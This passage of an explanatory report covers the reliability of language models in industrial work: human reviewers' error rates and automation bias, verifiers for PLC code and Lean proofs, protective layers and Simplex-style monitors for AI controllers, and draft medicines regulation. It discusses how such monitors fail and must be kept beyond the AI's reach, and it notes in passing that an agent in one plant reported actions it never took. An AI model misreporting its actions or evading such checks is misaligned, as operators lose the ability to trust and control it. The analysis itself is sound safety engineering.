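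Any errors in the calibration answers also carry over into the guarantee. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes this point about models that write database queries. A common way to mark a query is to run it and compare its results with a reference query's, but a wrong query can return the right rows by chance. The certified error rate would then be lower than the true one.

### What happens to the declined cases

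When a model abstains, a person has to handle the case. How many cases people must handle depends on the model's accuracy and on how well it ranks cases by how likely it is to get them wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases, while the other needed them to review 29.6 percent.

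Since the 1950s, engineers have estimated how often those people will be wrong, in a field called human reliability analysis. O'Reilly's *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)* defines human error probability as the chance that someone makes an error in a given task, and names a handbook for the US nuclear regulator as a common source of figures. That handbook, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed in 1983, puts the chance of misreading a digital display at about 1 in 1,000 and an analogue meter at 3 in 1,000. Checking other people's work is much less reliable. In routine work, a checker with written instructions misses about 1 error in 10, and one without them misses 1 in 5. A checker who has to take measurements misses 1 in 100. Many of these numbers are based on expert judgement.

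Reviewers of AI drafts have done considerably worse. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of those four, and only one doctor addressed them all. They left 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Ninety percent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

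The tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

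Training does not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received sound advice, although consulting the advice was optional.

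The maintenance example shows how much the reviewer matters. At a threshold of 0.95, the assistant gives 8 wrong answers and passes on 600 cases, of which 112 have a wrong draft. If the reviewer never spoils a right draft, the final count is:

| How a person handles the 600 declined cases | Wrong results in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Misses two-thirds of the wrong drafts, like the doctors | 83 |
| Misses one in ten, as in the handbook | 19 |
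| Works without seeing the draft and errs in 1 percent of cases | 14 |

Hiding the draft gives the best result here, but it also gives up the time that the draft would have saved.

### Rare errors are the hardest to see

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students searched for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because most of them erred in the same direction. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that researchers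 have found it hard to reduce.

A more accurate model can make its reviewers less careful. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people checked a simulated model that drew boxes around letters in an image. As the model improved, they became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. Their overall accuracy still rose, because the model made fewer errors.

A good threshold helps reduce this problem. The assistant's draft is wrong in about 19 percent of the cases it declines, so a reviewer sees a wrong draft every five or six cases. Only 2 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, and someone asked to check them all would probably miss many of the errors.

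Firms can also change what reviewers see. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20 percent but raised it to 50 percent in the practice images, on which reviewers got feedback. This reduced misses, as did asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave doctors a reminder of ChatGPT's average accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. Their scores rose by 7.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light may miss errors that the rating models also make, and models from different companies share many errors.

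### People are not 100 percent reliable either

Supporters of generative AI often point out that nobody expects people to be perfect. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009) cites estimates that human error contributes to 80 to 90 percent of accidents in the chemical industry. A model that fails less often than the person now doing the same job could make a plant safer without being perfect.

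The objection removes the demand for perfection, but it doesn't show that any particular model is as good as a person. A model may make more errors than a person or fewer. ABB's system got about 29 in 1,000 alarm settings wrong, whereas the handbook's estimate for a person reading a digital display is about one error in 1,000 readings. Those are different tasks, so a fair test would give engineers the same requirements documents as the system and count their errors too.

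If fifty plants use the same model, one misread abbreviation can also cause the same fault in all of them, while fifty engineers would be unlikely to make that mistake in the same week. A person who reviews the model's work is not an independent safeguard. If the model gets 12 percent of cases wrong and reviewers miss 10 percent of errors, 1.2 percent of cases would still be wrong after review. That estimate assumes reviewers catch the model's plausible errors as often as any others. A firm can measure the miss rate by planting known errors in the review queue. If reviewers miss 60 of 300, the share of cases still wrong after review is nearer 2.4 percent.

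## Can generated work be checked before it is used?

For some kinds of work, software can find errors that a human reviewer would miss. A verifier is a program or procedure that decides whether an output meets the specification. If the verifier is sound, it never accepts an output that violates the specification, so the model's failure probability affects only cost and delay. A model that gets nine programs in ten wrong needs ten attempts, on average, to produce a correct one, but every program that passes is correct.

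Most verifiers make mistakes of their own. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, m the miss rate (the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts) and f the false-rejection rate (the share of right outputs that it rejects). Then

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 200 are wrong, and the verifier misses 5 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 10 percent of the right ones. The verifier accepts 10 wrong programs and 720 right ones, so the error rate falls from 20 percent to 1.4 percent. To reach the Six Sigma target with the same model, the verifier could miss only about one in 80,000 wrong programs.

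The formula gives an average over many tasks. On a task that the model always gets wrong, every accepted output is wrong, and each retry adds another chance that the verifier will accept one. If the verifier misses 5 percent of wrong programs, and the misses are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that it will accept at least one of 20 wrong programs. A firm should therefore limit the number of attempts and then pass the case to a person.

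*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA that writes, checks and repairs PLC programs. Chen and colleagues ran a reconstruction of it with GPT-4o on their 301 tasks. It produced 163 wrong programs and accepted 6 of them, a miss rate of 3.7 percent. It also produced 138 correct programs but accepted only 69, partly because some had no up-to-date verdict. Checking reduced the error rate from 54 percent of all programs to 8 percent of accepted ones (6 of 75), but the system delivered an accepted program for only a quarter of the tasks.

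### Weaker and stronger checks

PLC code is a good test of this approach because engineers have nearly every kind of verifier for it. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format constraints during decoding | The output has a permitted form | Wrong content in the right form |
| Compilation | The toolchain can build the program | Wrong behaviour |
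| Tests | The outputs were right for the inputs tried | Other inputs, and errors between observations |
| Simulation | The simulated plant did the job safely | Untried conditions, and physics that the simulator leaves out |
| Model checking | No reachable state of the modelled program violates a stated property | Properties that nobody stated |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement holds in every case it covers | A wrong statement, or a bug in the checker |

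Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model is writing. Software works out which tokens could come next in a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If the customer-support system's format did not allow denials, the probability of denying the request would fall from 0.019 to zero, and the probability of looking up the order would rise from 0.637 to 0.649.

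This guarantee covers only the form of the output. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the first fault the compiler reported was a malformed statement, declaration or expression in 99 of 146 failed programs. A grammar could block those, but it would not stop the model from writing 500 where the requirements call for 2,500. A rigid format can also force the model to invent a value. If a form has a compulsory field for an alarm limit and the requirements don't give one, the model has to enter a number unless the designer allows "not stated".

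Compilation catches more failures but still misses many. Across eight models and four ways of generating programs, 84.0 percent of 9,632 attempts compiled and 72.1 percent behaved correctly. The compiler missed 1,148 of the 2,690 failures, or 43 percent.

Tests can miss faults if they check a program's outputs at the wrong moment. One shift register program written by GPT-4o set four outputs to 0000 when they should have been 0111. A reset corrected them two PLC cycles (scans) later, so a test that checked only the final outputs would have passed the program. Checking only the last scan missed 98 of 157 programs with wrong behaviour, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

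When a model also writes the tests, the tests can be wrong. In a small pilot by Chen and colleagues, a correct reference program passed every test in only 75 of 138 model-written test suites. Requiring programs to pass every test would have rejected a correct program nearly half the time. Suites that the reference program passed caught 99 of 135 planted faults.

Such tests are more useful for choosing among programs than for approving one. The researchers' method, CycleGen, writes five programs, repairs compilation errors and picks the one that does best on the tests. It raised the share of correct programs from 74.6 to 83.3 percent, using about nine times as many tokens. Even perfect selection would have raised the share to only about 86 percent, because in the remaining cases none of the five programs was correct.

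Testing a program's outputs doesn't show whether the lift carries the workpiece. For PLCWorld, Kim and colleagues connected programs to a simulated plant, in which grippers take time to close and sensors report the result. GPT-5.5's programs succeeded in 84 percent of the easy cases but only 25 percent of the hard ones, where separate jobs share equipment. The researchers also deliberately put a fault in each of 542 programs, and the evaluation detected all of them. But the simulator leaves out contact forces, so it would not show a heavy part slipping from a closed gripper, and the researchers have not compared its responses with measurements from real machines.

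### From a requirement to a checked program

Tests and simulations cover only the cases that someone runs, whereas a model checker tries to cover them all. This is a conventional program, and the "model" in its name is a mathematical description of the software under test. It starts from the program's initial state, works out every state that any inputs could lead to in the next scan, and repeats this until it finds no new states. If one of them violates the required property, the checker reports the sequence of inputs that led there. For the gripper and lift, the whole process might go like this:

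1. An engineer writes the requirement that the lift must not rise unless the gripper is holding the workpiece.
2. The engineer or a language model turns this into a formal property, G(lift_up → part_held). G means "always" and the arrow means "implies".
3. The language model writes a program that closes the gripper, waits two seconds and raises the lift.
4. The compiler checks the program, and any error messages go back to the language model.
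5. The model checker finds a sequence in which two seconds pass, the holding sensor stays off and the lift rises.
6. The language model receives that sequence and changes the program so that the lift waits for the sensor.
7. The new program goes through steps 4 and 5 again, because the repair may have broken something else. After a set number of failed repairs, an engineer takes over.

A program that never raises the lift also satisfies the property, so the repair loop could deliver such a program. To prevent this, the engineer needs a second property, such as G(part_held → F lift_up), where F means "eventually".

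LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC introduced versions of this loop in 2024. LLM4PLC added syntax checkers and model checkers to code generation, and domain experts saw a significant improvement, according to *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (2024). Agents4PLC divided planning, coding, debugging and validation among several agents. *AutoPLC* (2024) instead used error messages from the PLC maker's own tools, such as Siemens's TIA Portal. It repaired declarations first, because one missing declaration can cause many other errors.

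Tu and colleagues compared these systems with SemaPLC on 117 tasks, using seven language models and a separate model checker as the judge:

| System | Tasks passed, average of seven models | Tasks passed with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| SemaPLC without its skills and tools | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% |

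On average, 99.2 percent of SemaPLC's programs compiled, so nearly all its remaining failures were programs that compiled but didn't pass the formal check. A program needed to satisfy only 80 percent of its properties to pass, so one with five properties could violate one and still pass.

The judge also counted a property as failed whenever the model checker could not reach a verdict. In a separate set of 1,293 SemaPLC programs, the checker settled about three-quarters of the properties of programs without timers or decimal numbers, but for programs with timers it settled none of 174. The first gripper program, with its two-second wait, might therefore have received no verdict. Firms that accept only proven programs would have to reject such code even when it is right, which makes f in the formula very high.

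SemaPLC did less well when its code had to work inside a larger project. On 65 plant sections adapted from ABB's test material, 89.4 percent of its programs built successfully, but they averaged only 52.2 out of 100 for matching the reference program's outputs. Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from any of the four systems in their simulated plant. With GPT-5.5, direct generation succeeded on 28.7 percent of hard material-handling cases, AutoPLC on 31.2 percent and SemaPLC on 9.8 percent. On medium cases, SemaPLC beat direct generation. The researchers had to adapt all four systems to their benchmark, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

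Such systems can still save a lot of work. According to Midea and KUKA's internal project reports, PLC development time fell by an average of 45 percent, with engineers still in charge of commissioning.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics has much stronger verifiers. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a relatively small program, checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The check is the same whether a professor wrote the proof or a model produced it after a thousand failed attempts.

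On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one contained a sign error and the other two depended on its result. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. That difference is only weak evidence for the value of checking, because all three withdrawals came from one error, and a randomly placed error would have had about a 55 percent chance of landing in a manuscript without Lean code.

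Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code proved something other than the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

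Xena also shows how a small slip can change a formal statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that asks only for natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well formed but would reject any attempted proof. The greater danger is a slip that makes the statement true but much easier to prove, because Lean would then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

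The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traces this to a bug in the kernel. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the proof because of a different bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

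Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) concludes that independent checkers have achieved little, since its author knows of no case where one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura notes that the false proof needed two different bugs, one of which nanoda's developers had already fixed. Both are right about the facts, and a firm that uses a second checker should at least keep it up to date.

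Lean's developers have since verified a proof checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under human supervision. The proof rules out false theorems caused by programming mistakes in the checker, but not those caused by bugs in the compiler or the software that runs it. To guard against those bugs, the developers wrote a second version in another programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

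Engineers can apply the same method to software that has a clear specification. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this method because part of its specification is simply that decompressing a compressed file must give back the original. Engineers can rarely specify a plant's control system so briefly.

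### When the specification is wrong

A sound verifier guarantees only that the output meets the specification. If 1 percent of specifications contain a mistake that makes a conforming program fail in the plant, even a perfect verifier will let through about 10,000 faulty programs per million. A more accurate model would not help, because it would follow the mistaken specification more faithfully.

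Mistakes in specifications seem to be common. Tu and colleagues had to revise 53 of the 117 tasks they took from the Agents4PLC benchmark before they could run their comparison. Some properties contained wrong constants, and others contradicted one another. Some were tautologies, which are true whatever the program does, so a verifier that relied on them would accept any program. Other faults, such as duplicate properties, were less serious.

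The risk is greater when one model writes both the program and the properties. In an example from Kim and colleagues, Agents4PLC had to write a program for a machine that hands a workpiece to a receiver. The machine had to let go before the receiver could confirm that it had the workpiece, but the program waited for the confirmation before letting go. The generated properties contained the same misunderstanding, so the program passed every check even though it would have waited forever. Having another model write the properties might help, but different models make many of the same errors, as they do in voting.

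*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. The formal theorem can still be correct, but the Lean code gives no assurance about the written proof. A plant faces the same problem if the checked program and its manual describe different behaviour, since the technician will follow the manual.

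They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. Like the diagonal argument, this rules out only a general method for all texts, so an engineer can still clarify a single requirement. Careful clarification is most worthwhile when one specification covers many outputs. If a firm generates 10,000 alarm settings, several engineers can examine the rule that defines a correct setting, and software can then check every setting against it. But if each program needs its own properties, people may spend as long checking those as they would checking the code.

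### Work that has no verifier

For some industrial tasks, nobody can write a complete test of correctness in advance. The SafeFlow project of Siemens and the Austrian research centre Pro2Future includes such tasks as well as some that are easier to test. In *SafeFlow*, Jelidi, Kajmakovic and colleagues report that the project's assistant generated test code for PLCs with 93 percent correctness, and engineers can run that code to see what it does. The planned outputs also include hazard analyses and safety documents. Software can check that a hazard analysis has an entry for every pump and valve, but it can't check that every hazard has been found, because that would require the complete list of hazards that the analysis is meant to produce.

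Safety documents have a similar problem. The software part of IEC 61508 has over 50 documentation requirements, according to *AI Hallucination Cases* (Ladkin, 2025). Ladkin thinks no one would take seriously a language model's claim to have met them all. A program can confirm that each document exists, but not that its reasoning is sound or that the review it describes took place.

Fault diagnosis, plant design advice and shift report summaries also lack a complete verifier, although software can check some of the details. Commands to a running plant are different because software can compare a set-point with fixed limits in milliseconds, but usually can't tell in that time whether the change is a good idea.

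Sometimes the only conclusive check is to act on the answer. If an AI assistant diagnoses a blocked filter as the cause of low pressure, the technician can replace the filter and see whether the pressure recovers. This is a reasonable way to test advice when a mistake wastes only a filter and ten minutes, but not when the advice is that a machine is safe to open, because a mistake could injure the technician.

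## Can independent protective layers make an unreliable model safe to use?

If a language model wrongly tells a technician that a machine is safe to open, an interlock that cuts the power when the cover is lifted will usually prevent injury. The interlock works the same way whether the advice was right or wrong. Process plants use several separate protective layers, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. A language model in such a plant could make dangerous mistakes fairly often and still cause very few accidents, as long as the layers don't fail for the same reasons as the model.

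### Layers in a process plant

For example, in a vessel where pressure can build up, the control system adjusts a valve to keep the pressure near its set-point. If the pressure rises too far, an alarm prompts the operator to act. If it keeps rising, a safety function shuts off the feed. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) divide such a function into sensors, a logic solver that determines whether to act, and final elements such as a shutdown valve. The last layer is a relief valve, which the pressure itself pushes open before the vessel can burst.

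Engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis to work out whether these layers are enough:

1. They choose one accident and one event that could start it, and estimate how many times a year that event occurs.
2. They list the layers that could prevent the accident, and leave out any that could fail because of the starting event or together with another layer.
3. They estimate how likely each remaining layer is to fail when needed, and calculate

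accidents per year = starting events per year × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

4. They compare the result with the rate that the firm tolerates, and add or improve a layer if it is too high.

Suppose a language model changes set-points 1,000 times a year, and one change in 1,000 would burst the vessel if nothing intervened. The control system doesn't count as a protective layer here because it carries out the model's changes. The operator's response to the alarm is doubtful too, since an agent may report actions it never took, as happened in Joo and Kim's air-handling plant. The safety function therefore faces one demand a year. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, the accident rate is 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 per year, or one accident in 1,000 years. Adding a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands would extend that to 100,000 years.

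The model on its own would be about 11 times too dangerous for SIL 1 in continuous use. The layers also make the claim much easier to test. Without them, limiting accidents to one in 1,000 years would allow only one dangerous change in a million. Demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence would take about three million changes without a dangerous one. With the safety function in place, the firm needs to show only that fewer than one change in 1,000 is dangerous, which takes about 3,000 changes without a dangerous one.

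If the model makes 10,000 changes a year, the safety function faces ten demands a year and is no longer in low-demand mode. The formula now gives one accident in 100 years, but this may be wrong. Suppose the failure probability of 0.001 comes from faults such as a stuck valve, which stay hidden until an annual test. Such a fault lasts half a year on average, so the function must develop about 0.002 faults a year. With ten demands a year, a demand will usually occur between the fault and the next test, so the accident rate will be close to 0.002 per year, or one accident in 500 years. If the function instead has a design flaw that makes it fail on one particular kind of demand, accidents do increase in proportion to demands, as the formula assumes. Engineers therefore have to reassess the function against the hourly limits for high-demand mode.

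### Taking over before a shutdown

A shutdown is a drastic response to a bad set-point. Runtime assurance is meant to intervene earlier and keep the system running. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the system but has not been proved safe, a simple safe controller as a backup, and a monitor that switches between them.

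*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains why a protective layer can work even when no verifier exists. The monitor rejects commands that might make the system unstable and allows the rest, so it doesn't have to judge whether a command is correct. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal control software is complex, but the backup uses simpler control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the backup can handle.

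The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled it up.

The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, therefore treat finding the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller guarantees recovery, as a key step in setting the switching condition. For the pressure vessel, a simple version of that condition is

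switching pressure = pressure limit − fastest rise × (detection time + response time).

Suppose the pressure limit is 10 bar and the pressure can rise by 0.2 bar per second. If detection takes one second and closing the feed valve takes five, the monitor must switch at 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8 bar.

The protection fails if any of these numbers is too optimistic. The pressure reaches 10.6 bar if detection takes four seconds instead of one, or if detection is on time but the pressure rises by 0.3 bar per second, perhaps because an outlet is blocked. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a system's behaviour so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Switching earlier can allow for this, but it gives the untrusted controller less room to operate. A safe region drawn too cautiously has the same effect, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026)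 point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*.

Sometimes there is no safe state to return to. A robot arm can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a reactor that generates its own heat may keep getting hotter after the feed stops.

### How often the layers intervene

Several recent experiments have put language models or related models behind such layers. In Joo and Kim's plant, the safety layer blocked 41 percent of the agents' commands, but many of these were not dangerous. Eleven of the 25 blocked commands were for the chilled-water set-point, which the agents were not allowed to adjust, although the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting it along with the one they were allowed to use. Another nine would have taken a set-point's total change over the limit for the run.

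In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model choose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a program simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine limits. It blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals and substituted the last target it had accepted, if there was one. In 318 cases this corrected a harmful proposal. In 221 the proposed target was already right and the substitute was identical, and in 51 the run ended because no target had yet been accepted. Most blocks occurred because the purity target lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a slight overshoot counted as a violation.

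The program was weaker against gradual drift. After a disturbance, the model sometimes treated the disturbed readings as its new target and moved further from the real one with each decision. The program allowed the early steps because each was safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time it intervened, the last target it had accepted had also drifted, so the program could limit the error but not undo it. The drift had occurred in six runs of one test, but adding one instruction to the prompt prevented it in all ten.

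*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) found a similar weakness in a simulated chemical plant. The models could change set-points and switch on ready-made control loops, and a program simulated each action six hours ahead to check it. In one run, a model misdiagnosed a disturbance that ordinary control would have handled and took five actions. Each passed the check, but together they drained a vessel until an interlock stopped the plant 16.5 hours into the run. Interlocks stopped 3 of 156 runs in all. The main model, Claude Sonnet 5, had only 3 of 468 decisions rejected, and it completed all its runs even without the check.

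Robots need much faster checks. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, used a safety filter, which changes a command as little as possible instead of handing control to another controller. A generative model controlled a robot arm using camera images and written instructions, and the filter corrected about a quarter of the control steps. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the arm disturbed a nearby hazard from 65.6 to 27.3 percent. A physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. When the filter found no safe command, it executed the model's original one, so the arm had no protection at those moments.

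In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), a language model drove a simulated car with a Simplex monitor that checked for wrong-direction turns and for the car being stuck. The monitor never switched controllers in 96 runs, even though the car broke traffic rules. *LabGuard* (2026) reports an intervention rate of at most 0.5 percent for simulated laboratory robots, at the opposite extreme from Rosenthal's column.

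| Experiment | Setting | How often the layer intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Joo and Kim | Real air-handling plant | 41% of set-point commands |
| Rosenthal | Simulated distillation column | 32% of proposals |
| Agarwal | Simulated robot arm | About 25% of control steps |
| Alhazmi, main model | Simulated chemical plant | 0.6% of decisions |
| *LabGuard* | Simulated laboratory robots | At most 0.5% |
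| *Causal Scene Narration*, Simplex switch | Simulated car | Never in 96 runs |

To interpret how often a protective layer blocks the model, a firm has to examine what the layer blocked and what it let through. The rate can be low because the model is good or because the layer checks for the wrong failures, and it can be high because the model is dangerous or because someone set a limit in the wrong place.

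### What independence requires

Sharing even one sensor can undo most of the protection in the set-point example. Suppose one dangerous change in 50 happens because a pressure sensor reads too low, and the safety function fails to act because it uses the same sensor. With one dangerous change a year, the accident rate is about 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021 per year, or one accident in 48 years instead of one in 1,000 years. Almost all the risk comes from this common-cause failure.

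A layer therefore needs its own sensors, data and model of the plant. But on Agarwal's physical arm, the model and the filter shared one external camera. In Alhazmi's experiment, the language models and the program that checked them shared a simulator, which knew the exact state of the plant and the disturbance acting on it. In a real plant, an error in that simulator could mislead both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that a second copy of the same design doesn't solve the problem, because copies share design faults.

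The AI must also be unable to change or bypass the layer. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) adds that every command must pass through the layer before it reaches the motors. A firm should also check whether the AI can weaken the layer indirectly, for example if a maintenance assistant gives a technician the wrong trip pressure and the technician enters it.

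Using another language model as the monitor makes independence harder to establish and gives up the simplicity that makes a monitor trustworthy. In *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker*, Athe, Lin and Dinh (2024) trained the now outdated GPT-3.5 to warn operators when a reactor's readings left their permitted ranges. One line of ordinary code can compare a temperature with two fixed limits, but the model tended to recommend an immediate shutdown whatever the reading was.

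Simple rules also have gaps. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), rule-based checks allowed 26 to 39 percent of unsafe robot commands. Checks that used language models allowed none, but blocked too many safe commands to be practical. Independent layers suit hazards that a sensor can measure, because a rule on pressure is easier to write than a rule on everything a household robot might do.

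### Safe but unproductive

Protective layers limit harm, but they don't improve the model's decisions. If 3 percent of the 1,000 yearly set-point changes are wrong but within the limits, the safety function will allow all 30, and the plant may make 30 batches of poor product. The dangerous changes are expensive even when the safety function works, because ten demands a year mean about ten shutdowns. If each stops production for a day, the plant loses ten days a year. A firm may therefore need a more reliable model to stay profitable, even if its layers already make the plant safe enough.

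In 60 runs the plant needed no help, but Alhazmi's models intervened in 40 of them. Only one of those interventions led to a shutdown. Across all the runs, however, average output was 6 to 12 percent lower than with full conventional control, which had no shutdowns. The models did much better than a reduced form of conventional control, under which the plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs, so they may be more useful where a plant lacks the full version. Lower output can also be the right choice. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), a language model kept a simulated reactor stable by reducing the feed, and therefore production, after the reactor's cooling deteriorated.

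The layers can also make performance worse. When *Causal Scene Narration* added a monitor that braked whenever a collision seemed less than two seconds away, false alarms left the car stopping and starting until it ran out of time, and its average driving score fell from 32.5 to 22.0. A fixed limit on steering lowered the score of an improved version from 40.5 to 35.7, because it cut short the sharp turns the car needed to avoid obstacles. With Agarwal's filter, the share of runs in which the arm avoided a stationary hazard but didn't finish its task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 percent.

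This loss can be avoided. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) used a filter to protect the whole body of a simulated robot arm and any object it was holding. This raised the share of collision-free runs from 23.1 to 91.2 percent, and the arm also completed more tasks than it did without the filter.

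## What do standards bodies and regulators allow today?

A plant that puts a language model behind protective layers still has to satisfy an assessor or a regulator. As of December 2026, most of the texts that would govern such a system are drafts. Medicines inspectors have proposed barring generative models from critical work. Committees for safety equipment and railways would allow or restrict AI depending on what it does. In the car industry, a firm can use evidence to argue that its own system is safe.

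### Medicines: a ban on critical uses

The draft *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, contains the plainest ban on generative AI. PIC/S and the European Commission jointly consulted on the draft from July to October 2025. The annex would become part of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules that drug makers must follow. It covers AI in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

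The draft covers only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Models whose outputs might differ "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the draft explicitly applies this ban to generative AI and large language models. In non-critical applications, a firm may use them if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

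Differing outputs are a weak reason to ban language models, because the right serving software can make a model give the same output for the same input without making it more accurate. A model run that way would pass the draft's test of determinism but still be banned.

Other parts of the draft address errors more directly. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the firm first has to measure how well that process works. The developers must not have seen the test data, which must include rare cases and every relevant subgroup. When a model's confidence is very low, the firm should consider having it return "undecided".

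Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that these requirements conflict with how language models work, whatever happens to the ban. A firm doesn't know what data a model was trained on, so it can't easily prove that the data didn't include its test cases. The model's explanations come after the fact, and its probabilities don't measure whether an answer is true. The test data problem is the easiest to solve, because the draft lets a firm collect test data after training ends. A model trained last year can't have seen last month's plant records. But the firm would need new records for each new model, and it would still need a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones.

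ISPE (2025), an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, asked regulators to loosen the draft rule by allowing generative models in critical uses if a firm evaluates them rigorously and justifies the risk. It objected that the draft has only two categories, critical and non-critical, although risk is a matter of degree. The draft also doesn't define "direct impact", so a cautious firm might treat too many uses as critical.

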